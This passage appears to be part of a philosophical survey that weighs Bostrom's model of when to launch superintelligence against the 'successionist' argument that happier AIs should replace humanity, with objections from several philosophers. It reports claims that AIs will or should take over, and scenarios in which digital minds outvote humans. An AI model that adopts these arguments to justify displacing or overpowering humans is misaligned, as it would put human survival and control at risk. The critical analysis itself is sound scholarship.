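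The assumption about yearly deaths also has a large effect. A yearly risk of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of just over 8 billion. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, a risk of roughly 0.75 per cent. The model therefore overstates the initial yearly deaths from waiting about threefold, because most people are young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the danger falls to about 6 per cent, not 19. Starting from 20 per cent, that means waiting around ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the ageing of today's population. The case for hurrying is thus much weaker than the table suggests, even if one accepts the rest of the argument.

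A later version of the model divides time into two phases. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so safety improves at a moderate pace. Once they have the system itself, they can test it and perhaps use it to help with safety research, so progress is very fast for a few months, fairly fast for another year, and then slow. This pattern favours what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and pausing just before using it widely.

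For example, suppose superintelligence is five years away and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if today's danger, meaning the chance that the system kills everybody, is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. Safety tests help because people can launch early if the system passes and wait if it fails. If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the estimates average 50 per cent, testing in this scenario lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average danger at launch from 20 to 17 per cent, which is still about one in six.

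The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to secret military projects or turning into a permanent ban. It says its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads it as mostly favouring a rush, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people.

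### How much extra years are worth

The simplest formula treats 1,000 years of life as 25 times as valuable as 40, but few people value life that way. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. To allow for this, the paper uses an estimate from health economics in which value rises with roughly the 0.74th power of the amount of life. This lowers the simple formula's break-even chance only from 96 to 91 per cent.

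Impatience matters much more. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,000 expected years are worth about 32. The break-even chance drops from 96 per cent to 44 per cent, because a year of life in the 2400s is worth almost nothing now.

Someone could go further and argue that about seventy years is a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom replies that old age seems worth little today because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whether a healthy 300-year-old would want another 700 years, or whether anyone today should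 risk their life for those extra years.

### Young and old

People of different ages should want different launch dates. If *L*₁ is 1,000 years, today's danger is 50 per cent and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, the formula implies that someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years. The real gap is probably wider, because the formula uses a constant risk of dying, and the younger person's risk is tiny for the next few decades.

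Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Many grandparents would give up some of their own chances to protect a grandchild, but Bostrom replies that grandchildren love their grandparents too, so these wishes may roughly cancel out. They may not, though, because a failed launch would take seventy years from a child and perhaps five from her grandfather, who may well think her loss matters more than his.

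### Outcomes the model leaves out

In the model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a very long life. The commenter cousin_it thinks a third outcome is more likely than people admit: powerful people get AI to obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a life in servitude is as bad as 1,000 good years are good, each percentage point of its probability counts against a launch as much as two percentage points of the chance of death, and more if it is worse than that.

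The benefits might also go to very few people. If the world's 3,000 or so billionaires were the only people to live 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The break-even chance of death would then be close to zero for the population as a whole but still 97 per cent for the billionaires, who might have more influence over the decision than anyone else.

Medicine could also extend life without superintelligence, and the paper accepts that this would change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Another commenter complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but that it has been slow so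 far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, but the paper's main results give little indication of how likely that is.

### Risk without consent

A heart patient can decide for herself whether to have an operation, but an AI launch would affect eight billion people at once, including those who refused. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Bostrom's paper gives the decision to a planner who adds up years of life and ignores what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that we can work out what a choice would do for people without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give any developer permission to act on it.

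A delay would also happen without everyone's consent. One supporter of faster development argued that a government that blocks a cure harms patients just as surely as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another commenter replied that people whose cure is delayed miss a benefit but are not harmed by anyone. The gunman comparison has some force against a ban on medical AI, but much less against a ban on a launch that might kill everyone, because stopping a surgeon who is endangering the whole hospital protects the other patients. A developer who launches a lethal AI kills people, and people have a stronger claim that others not kill them than that others save them.

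A commenter illustrated the difference with a case based on one of the paper's footnotes, which allows *p* to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first deal worse, since the survivors of the second could have children.

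Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance. If so, the morality of launching a superintelligence depends on how people act toward others as well as on life expectancy. But launching one would also be an act, so the distinction does not clearly help justify it.

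### People not yet born

The paper deliberately takes a person-affecting view that gives no weight to people who don't yet exist. Habryka compared this to advising someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care whom he kills to avoid it, an attitude he called "deeply sociopathic." He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Another commenter objected to the insult, saying that many altruistic people sincerely believe morality is about helping those who exist rather than creating more happy people. Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible position. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations.

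Even a little concern for later generations changes the result. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, while people who value only their own survival should accept a higher one. A commenter on Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance that the launch kills everyone falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

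## The argument that AIs should replace humans if their lives would be better

Concern for later generations usually counts in favour of protecting humanity. But if the later generations could be AIs with better lives than ours, the same concern might count against it. The argument has four premises:

1. What matters is how much good the future contains.
2. AIs could get more good than humans, or better kinds of good, out of the same resources.
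3. Humans and AIs compete for those resources.
4. It doesn't matter whose good it is.

Therefore, humans should not want to win a contest against AIs that would live better.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Earth supplies 1,000 units of resources a year. A human uses 10 units and gets 1 point of wellbeing from them, while an AI uses 1 unit and gets 2 points. A world of 100 humans produces 100 points a year, a world of 1,000 AIs produces 2,000, and an even split of the resources produces 1,050. Moving 10 units from a human to AIs loses 1 point and gains 20, so each human replaced adds 19 points a year, and the total is highest when no humans remain.

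The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar result in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible. He imagined *utility monsters*, who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them, which Nozick thought unacceptable. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that some AIs could be real utility monsters.

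### Four versions

The philosopher Derek Shiller sets out the argument most carefully, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. Humans have these failings because evolution selected for survival rather than happiness.

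He then adds the principle that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if we can do so while giving up comparatively little ourselves, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause addresses a well-known puzzle. If we keep burning coal, different people will meet and have children, so the people who suffer from the warmer climate in 2150 would not have existed otherwise. They can't say that burning coal made them worse off, yet most people think it would wrong somebody or at least be wrong.

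Shiller argues that anyone who agrees should accept his principle too. A choice that determines who will exist makes the future better or worse without raising or lowering any particular person's wellbeing, so a duty not to choose the worse future looks much like a duty to choose the better one. And if only harms to the future counted, we could hardly do anything, since almost every large policy harms somebody in the long run.

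He concludes that once AIs can live significantly better than humans on fewer resources, we should engineer our own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would live in comfort with AIs for company. People would keep the right to have children. He calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species," but he doesn't say that refusing would be wrong.

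The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a warmer version of the argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* cites Moravec's similar remark that he is less alarmed than many people because he considers future machines our progeny. This version relies on the machines being *our* children. If that matters, then it matters whose good it is, which Shiller's version denies, and premise 4 is false. Moravec's version therefore gives us no reason to make way for wonderful aliens, though Shiller's could require it. The comparison with children also has limits, since children may inherit from their parents but may not hasten their deaths.

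Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding what works), argues mainly that succession *will* happen. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed us.

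None of these steps is about how well anyone's life would go, so even if all four are true, they don't show that people should be pleased. An outcome can be inevitable and still be bad, as an asteroid impact could be. Sutton gives separate reasons for being pleased. He says that understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science, and that designed minds would begin a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He also says it feels like a choice whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would be little reason to be pleased, because the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

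The fourth step is also less certain than it looks. Humans did gain power over chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans rarely govern the rest, so how much power intelligence brings depends on the size of the intelligence gap and on existing institutions. Sutton also wants any change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with calling succession inevitable, because people could then refuse it. His further reason for giving up control is moral. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that some should be more like citizens. That is a good reason to give such AIs rights if they are moral patients, but being a citizen doesn't normally involve replacing the other citizens.

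Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks which AIs would deserve to take over. The page for his podcast episode *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* describes a series about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity." He calls such an intelligence a "worthy successor." He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now, but AI might carry it much further. An AI that felt nothing would not be a worthy successor, however clever it was. Someone could therefore agree with Faggella and still want to stop every AI that companies are building.

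### Who says it in 2026

The image of the torch comes from a talk Faggella gave at a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported that the event was invitation-only and that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could be just a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

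Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived. He said that AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on in some sense. This argument concerns the survival of human culture rather than whether the AIs would have good lives. A biologist at the same table preferred merging humans with AI, though he expected only a select group of people to survive.

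Vox says that such views are becoming highly influential, and some of its evidence is direct. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." Vox also cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed thinkers from the movement among his "patron saints," and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me." This evidence is weaker, because people can want faster AI without wanting humanity to end. The symposium shows that some people at leading companies take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show how many do.

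Sutton repeated his position in February. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (2026), he suggests seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and urges people to welcome it with courage and pride.

Musk may have changed his mind since 2015. After he posted in October about spreading superintelligence to the stars, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that Musk had recently claimed we were building a successor species and had suggested that AI models might be moral patients. Torres quotes both reactions, but they are interpretations of a few short posts, and the October post gives no argument.

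Torres also says that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want AI to take over. This is an exaggeration, and Torres cites no survey, but Vox agrees that the average person would probably find the symposium's answers repugnant. Unpopularity is a serious practical problem for a version like Shiller's, which depends on people agreeing to it, but it doesn't show that the moral argument is wrong.

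### Whether AIs would live better

Shiller accepts that a sceptic who finds the conclusion absurd can infer that at least one assumption is false. The case for Premise 2, an obvious one to doubt, is stronger than it may seem.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and they list nine ways in which digital minds could become one. The simplest is needing fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

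AIs might also enjoy life more. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal could improve them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures, and AI designers wouldn't have to copy this. If wellbeing means getting what you want, designers could make an AI whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. This may be a stronger objection to that theory of wellbeing than an argument in favour of the AI. If wellbeing includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, AIs might have more friends, keep them longer and finish harder projects. The human brain is also unlikely to be the best possible size for turning resources into wellbeing.

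*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* confuses super-beneficiaries with large populations. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual who gets more out of resources than any human could, but the first of the nine ways is that digital minds could become very numerous, and a crowd of ordinary AIs is not a utility monster. The difference matters to anyone who gives priority to the worst off. A single extremely happy AI would have a weak claim to more resources because it already has so much, while a billion poor AIs facing early deletion would have strong claims.

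Humans could improve too, with better medicine and perhaps genetic changes. Shiller replies that building a good life from scratch is probably easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. The first point is a guess about future technology, but the second is harder to answer unless people are willing to give up their bodies.

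This argument fails if AIs feel nothing. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that they never will, because emotion depends on a central nervous system that connects the mind to the body and the world. When we are afraid, for example, our hearts beat faster and blood rushes to our muscles. Stewart says that nobody can manufacture or simulate such a system, because it has to grow. On this view, an AI could only imitate feelings, as a psychopath imitates sympathy, so it could neither enjoy life nor really understand why murder is wrong.

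Stewart describes well how human emotions involve the body, but this doesn't show that every emotion must involve a body like ours. Shiller sketches an opposing argument. We think animals have experiences because they behave somewhat as we do and because similar processes in their brains cause the behaviour. If engineers built artificial neurons that did the same work as natural ones and connected them in the same way, we would have a similar reason to think the result had experiences. He admits that this is only a basic argument. It applies best to machines that closely copy a brain, since a chatbot can behave like a person for very different reasons.

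If we go by expected value, the argument can survive doubt about whether AIs feel anything. In the example, AIs get 2 points of wellbeing from each unit of resources and humans get 0.1, so a 5 per cent chance that AIs feel anything would make them as good a use of resources as humans. But AIs might also suffer. If they have a 20 per cent chance of good lives worth 2 points and a 20 per cent chance of equally bad ones, their expected wellbeing is zero.

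People could also wait and find out whether AIs have good lives, which makes a large difference because extinction is permanent. Suppose the future lasts a million years, and there is a 10 per cent chance that AIs have good lives and a 90 per cent chance that they feel nothing. Replacing humans now gives an expected 0.1 × 2,000 × 1,000,000, or 200 million points. Suppose instead that people study the question for 1,000 years, settle it, and let AIs replace them only if the answer is yes. The expected total rises to about 290 million, because the delay takes up only a thousandth of the time and avoids the risk of an empty future. So even someone who cares only about the total should be in no hurry. This reasoning fails if the question can never be settled. Shiller considers that view very reasonable, but anyone who holds it has no good evidence for premise 2.

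### Killing, having children and creating AIs

Suppose a stranger offers to make your daughter disappear and replace her with a slightly happier girl. The offer is monstrous, even though total happiness would rise. Premises 1 and 4 seem to treat people as containers of wellbeing, so that creating a happier person makes up for losing an existing one. But parents love their daughter herself rather than the happiness she contains.

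This is a powerful objection to a lethal AI takeover. It is weaker against Shiller, who doesn't want to replace any existing person. He compares creating AIs instead of humans to parents choosing which child to have, and cites the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the possible child they expect to have the best life. A couple who choose one embryo over another don't kill anyone's child. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if the child with the better life is an AI.

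However, premise 1 doesn't distinguish between the gentle plan and the murderous one. In the example, supporting a human yields 19 fewer points a year than using the same resources for AIs. If 100 humans die out steadily over a century, the total is 95,000 points lower than if they were painlessly massacred on the first day. Someone who cares only about the total would have to prefer the massacre. Shiller doesn't, because his principle requires us to help future generations only when the sacrifice to ourselves is comparatively small. This limit is sensible, but accepting it means abandoning premise 1 as stated. It now matters how a good future comes about, and people alive today have claims that a larger total can't simply override. His argument therefore doesn't weaken the right of self-defence.

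The limit also makes extinction unlikely. If nine in ten people found the argument convincing and had no children, but the other 800 million or so had three children per couple, their numbers would grow by half each generation, and humanity would be back to 8 billion after about six generations. Since Shiller respects people's right to have children, his plan would probably lead to a world that humans and AIs share, at least for a long time, unless someone pressured those who refused. It may also harm living people more than he allows, since some would find their own lives less worthwhile if no one came after them.

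A person can also deny that there is any reason to create the AIs, because on the person-affecting view, AIs that never exist lose nothing. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who goes further and argues that we have reason *not* to create beings whose needs would outweigh ours, because we might then owe them everything.

They reply that the strict person-affecting view rules out too much, because it would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. A milder view could give some weight to future beings and more to existing ones. The result would then depend on how much more, and it would no longer follow that humans should give up everything.

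Premise 4 is easy to confuse with a rule against discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. One can accept this rule and still reject replacement, because treating AIs as equals doesn't oblige anyone to build more of them, just as treating all children equally doesn't oblige anyone to have more. The rule also protects humans, since it forbids killing a person to make room for an AI as much as deleting an equal AI to make room for a person. Another reply, partiality, is that we may favour our own even if AIs matter as much as we do.

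### The plastic forest

Premise 1 assumes that we understand what is good well enough to produce as much of it as possible. One critic of successionism questions this with a parable. A stranger meets you in a forest and offers you a much better one, with plastic plants and drones that provide more of everything you enjoy. You say that you like real plants because they grow, smell nice, house insects and rustle in the wind. The stranger promises plastic plants that do all of this more and calls you backward for hesitating. If you can't list everything that makes a forest good, you probably can't list everything that makes love or happiness good either, and a machine that maximised what was on your list might destroy whatever you forgot.

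The critic adds that simple measures of value lead to absurd results when people maximise them. Some technologists, for example, say that complexity makes things valuable, but a standard definition measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and random noise scores highest. If value meant maximising *entropy*, or disorder, the best universe would be a cloud of gas, while minimising it would favour a frozen, motionless one.

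More familiar measures can fail in the same way. Suppose the real value of a life is its pleasure multiplied by its friendship, and a designer has 10 points to divide between them. An even division gives 5 × 5, or 25. A designer who measures only pleasure will put all 10 points into it, which gives the highest possible score on that measure but a real value of 10 × 0, or 0.

Several readers of the parable rejected it. One thought plastic plants were a straw man and described a better living forest. Its trees are as tall as redwoods and have natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms light the way at night, the bears never attack anyone, and there are no ticks. The reader also pointed out that loggers have already cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, so people who defend forests as they are may be defending the results of earlier damage. Another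 reader thought the stranger was clearly right and couldn't tell what the critic believed.

The improved forest is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no forest or mind could be better than those we have. But even the reader who described it wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Keeping the old forests also lets people go back to them if the new one has a fault that nobody foresaw, whereas nobody could go back after human extinction.

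Shiller has answers to similar worries. If a good life needs obstacles, designers can give AIs obstacles, and it would be remarkable luck if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. If variety matters, AIs could differ from one another far more than people do, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities. These answers are good if we already know which obstacles and which kinds of variety make life better. The parable casts doubt on whether we know this, and being able to design any mind we like, as Shiller assumes we can, would not give us that knowledge.

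### Whether there is enough for both

The invented example leaves humans with nothing because its resources are fixed and small. This resembles the Earth in the near future, where people already use much of the land for farming. But the technology that could create billions of AIs with excellent lives might also produce enormously more wealth. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing it:

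| Policy | Share for AIs | Share for humans | Value for someone who counts only total wellbeing | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 100% | Far below B | Best |
| B | 100% | None | Best | Disastrous |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% | About 99.99% of B | Perhaps over 90% of A |

In a world a million times as rich as ours, 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times everything humanity has now. That could support everyone alive in luxury, not just the token communities Shiller would allow. Someone who cares only about the total would still slightly prefer B, but would give up almost nothing by accepting C. Since neither side can be sure of getting the outcome it prefers, both have good reason to accept C in advance.

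The figure of 90 per cent needs further support, because it depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to people. Suppose that each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same amount, and that the future is a trillion times as rich as today. Policy A then gives humans twelve such increases and C gives them eight, or two-thirds as much improvement. To reach 90 per cent, people would have to value continuing at today's standard of living, instead of dying out, as much as about 28 tenfold increases. Perhaps they would. Even if the true figure is lower, C is far better for humans than B, and AIs give up almost nothing under it.

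So premise 3 is much weaker than it first appears. Humans and AIs may compete for every unit of resources, but their interests don't have to conflict much, because a very rich future could give humans what they need and still leave nearly everything for AIs, even if the AIs are utility monsters.

Making the division last is much harder. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income. Suppose a government has $8 trillion a year to share among 8 billion people, or $1,000 each, and then 792 billion digital minds come into existence with an equal claim. Everyone now gets $10. If a digital mind can live on $5 a year, it will do well, but people will starve. If votes are also equal, the digital minds can rewrite the rules about property and taxes.

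To prevent this, society would have to favour humans or limit how fast digital minds can multiply. A limit sounds unfair, since few people would accept one on human births. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely regulate the machine, perhaps by making parents show that they could support the children. And if people could copy themselves before an election, we might make each person share one vote with all their copies. Rules like these don't insult digital minds, because we would apply them to ourselves.

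We could also design most digital minds to want to keep the agreement, so that they protect the human share even though they could easily take it. This might work, but it may be wrong to design someone to consent to an arrangement that favours us. Many people accept teaching children to respect their elders, but they would be more troubled by parents who edited a child's genes to guarantee it. The agreement would also have to survive many later generations of AIs, some of them designed by other AIs.

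A supporter of replacement might answer that even 0.01 per cent of a vast future is enough for a huge number of blissful lives. That matters decisively if only the total counts. But by the same reasoning, it would be wrong for anyone to spend money on her own children when strangers could benefit more, and few people live by that rule or think they ought to. The supporter is now asking humans to die out for the last hundredth of a per cent of that future, rather than to avoid an enormous loss.

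### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and looks for reasons, other than the strength of its arguments, why it could be popular among people who build AI. Many of them know the arguments that AI could end in catastrophe, yet they also speed up its development, and almost everyone wants to see themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the wrong side of history, and believe from experience that technology usually makes life better. Each of these feelings and beliefs conflicts with some of the others.

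An idea that removes the tension has a good chance of spreading, whether or not it is true. According to Kulveit, people want a story in which working on AI makes them heroes, history is on their side and the future is good. Successionism offers all three, and it can build on ideas many people already accept. If humans are cruel apes, losing them seems less tragic. If moral progress means caring about ever more kinds of beings, defending humans can look like bigotry. If AIs are our children, it seems natural for them to inherit from us. And if succession is inevitable, nobody has to feel responsible for it.

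Kulveit's account is plausible, but it is not based on interviews or surveys comparing successionists with other people. A commenter objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas of doom, and conceded that several different examples would have been better than one. He also thinks successionism is false and lists some reasons in an appendix. One is that its defenders often argue that some kind of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that whatever kind we are likely to get would be good.

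Each side has a psychological explanation for the other's view. Shiller suggests that people resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own species, and compares this to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Kulveit suggests that people accept a similar conclusion because it comforts them. Both explanations could be right, but neither would make the four premises any stronger or weaker.

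The origin of a belief does affect how much weight we should give to the fact that somebody holds it. If AI researchers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, their enthusiasm is poor evidence for it, however well they understand AI. Likewise, if most people would feel disgust at any proposal to replace them, their disgust at successionism is poor evidence against it.

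## Reasons to side with humanity that do not require humans to be better

The argument for letting AIs replace humans assumes that the future should go to whoever would live best in it. Someone can reject that assumption without claiming that humans would live better than AIs. A father who learns that the children next door are cleverer and happier than his own doesn't consider trading his children for them. Several philosophers have given reasons to want humanity to continue that would still hold if AIs turned out to be happier or wiser than people.

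### Work for people who come later

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. (By "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after you.) He thinks most people would be appalled and would find many of their activities less worth doing. He thinks few would say that it doesn't matter because they won't be there to see it, or calculate whether the end of all torture made up for the end of all love. A cancer researcher may work toward a cure that she doesn't expect until long after her death, but she might well stop if nobody would be alive to need it.

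Part of the horror is that the asteroid would kill the people you love. To remove that part, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still live to the usual age, but humanity is about to end. James's characters lose interest even in sex, and the government opens porn shops to encourage it in case fertility returns. Scheffler assumes only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many things they do, and calls this the *afterlife conjecture*.

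If the conjecture is true, people are less selfish than they seem. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody comes after them. Since that would be a catastrophe and ordinary mortality isn't, Scheffler concludes that in some respects the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own survival.

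One could explain the catastrophe by self-interest, since the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that well-programmed robot carers would solve that problem, but he finds it unbelievable that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. If he is right, Shiller's gentle extinction would deprive living people of much of what makes their work worth doing, however good the AIs' company was.

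Scheffler expects people in an infertile world to go on wanting relief from severe pain, and probably to go on valuing their friends. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought they would go on valuing much more, including whatever they value for its own sake. A violinist, for example, may find playing worthwhile even if there will be no one to listen in the twenty-second century. Scheffler is unsure about such cases. If a historian lost interest in Bulgarian military history on learning that humanity was ending, she might be making a mistake, or she might have discovered why history had mattered to her.

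Humanity will end eventually, which creates a further problem. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher reports an objection from Mark Johnston's otherwise admiring review of *Death and the Afterlife* for Boston Review. Johnston objects that if each generation needs the next one to give its life a point, life is a Ponzi scheme. The last generation's life would have no point, so neither would the life of the generation before it, and so on back to ours.

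This follows only if the dependence is total. Let *d* be the share of a life's point that depends on the next generation's lives having one. The last generation then keeps 1 − *d* of the point its lives would otherwise have had, the one before it keeps (1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *d*), or 1 − *d*², and the *k*th generation from the end keeps 1 − *d*ᵏ. If *d* is 1, no one's life has any point, as Johnston fears. If *d* is one half, the last generation keeps 50 per cent and the tenth from the end keeps 99.9 per cent. So we needn't worry about the universe running down in billions of years, though we should worry about being the last generation or the one before it.

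### Whether AI heirs would do

Scheffler wrote in a footnote that nonhuman persons might be some consolation if humans were about to disappear, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubted that they would seem just as good. People want what he calls a personalised relation to the future, which they can have if they can imagine a world where they would still feel at home. He compares dying with such a relation to leaving a party early, and a future without one to a gathering of strangers.

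AIs that had learned from human writing would be more familiar to us than most strangers, and Danaher thinks they could be our descendants as well as humans could, or better. He argues that future lives help give our own lives meaning, so we have reason to make such lives more likely. Artificial offspring could be tougher than biological ones, and so more likely to survive. He has in mind humanlike robots that perceive the world roughly as we do and share enough of our values to continue our projects, but don't get our diseases. He argues that creating them would benefit us by giving our present lives more meaning, and doesn't claim that we have an overall duty to create anyone.

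Danaher infers from the infertile world that biological parenthood isn't all that matters, since people without any special tie to the next generation would despair too. He then claims that what matters is living in a similar way, not belonging to the same species. The thought experiments don't support this second claim. In both of them humans vanish and nothing replaces them, so we can't tell whether the harm comes from losing humans or from having no successors at all. Testing this would require imagining the infertile world with robot children in it. Some people would surely find the robots comforting, and others would find them the saddest part of that world.

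He also dismisses too easily the worry that the heirs might not feel anything. We can't observe other people's experiences directly, he says, so we should worry no more that robots would be unfeeling than that all future humans would be. But future humans would have brains like ours, while a robot, like a chatbot, could behave like a person for very different reasons.

His condition about shared values is a problem for anyone who wants AIs to win by force. Heirs can carry on our projects only if they care about much of what we care about, and most of us care a great deal about not dying and about our children not dying. AIs that met this condition would probably want to keep us around, and exterminating humanity would clearly show that they hadn't met it.

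Danaher allows that humans and artificial offspring could both continue, and by his own reasoning that looks like the better policy. Suppose the human line has an 80 per cent chance of lasting and an artificial line has a 90 per cent chance. Replacing the human line with the artificial one raises the chance that a line lasts from 80 to 90 per cent. Keeping both raises the chance that at least one lasts to 98 per cent if the two risks are independent, since both then fail only 2 per cent of the time. The risks may not be independent, because the AIs might end the human line.

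Scheffler's argument thus gives people a strong reason to avoid extinction but little reason to avoid losing control. If AIs governed well and people went on having children, the chain of generations would continue. An AI might cure cancer before the cancer researcher did, but that would be a different kind of disappointment, and it could happen just as easily if humans kept all the power and used AI as a tool.

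### Humanity as something to cherish

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that we have reason to keep humanity going because it has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake and not for what it brings about, and sustaining it is the fitting response to that value. He contrasts this with the reason that we should maximize the number of happy lives. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick thinks humanity is special because of its capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history.

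A thought experiment separates the two reasons. Trillions of happy people could all live at once and then die out, or the same number could live in succession over a much longer time. Someone who cares only about the number of happy lives has no reason to prefer the second. Frick does, because humanity, which he considers precious, would last longer. He can also deny that we should fill the universe with people, since cherishing a thing doesn't mean wanting as much of it as possible. A person can love the Great Sphinx of Giza and not want another one. In the same way, someone can want humanity to last without being obliged to create a trillion blissful AIs.

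Finneron-Burns objects that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If we can respect the value of humans without making more of them, we can respect it while letting humanity go extinct, a conclusion that Frick has told her he doesn't intend. She suggests comparing humanity to a forest instead. You can preserve a forest without planting others, but you have to replace its trees. This seems to repair the argument rather than refute it, because preserving a forest requires enough trees, not as many as the land will hold. It is unclear how many humans are enough, but we don't need an exact number when the alternative is having none.

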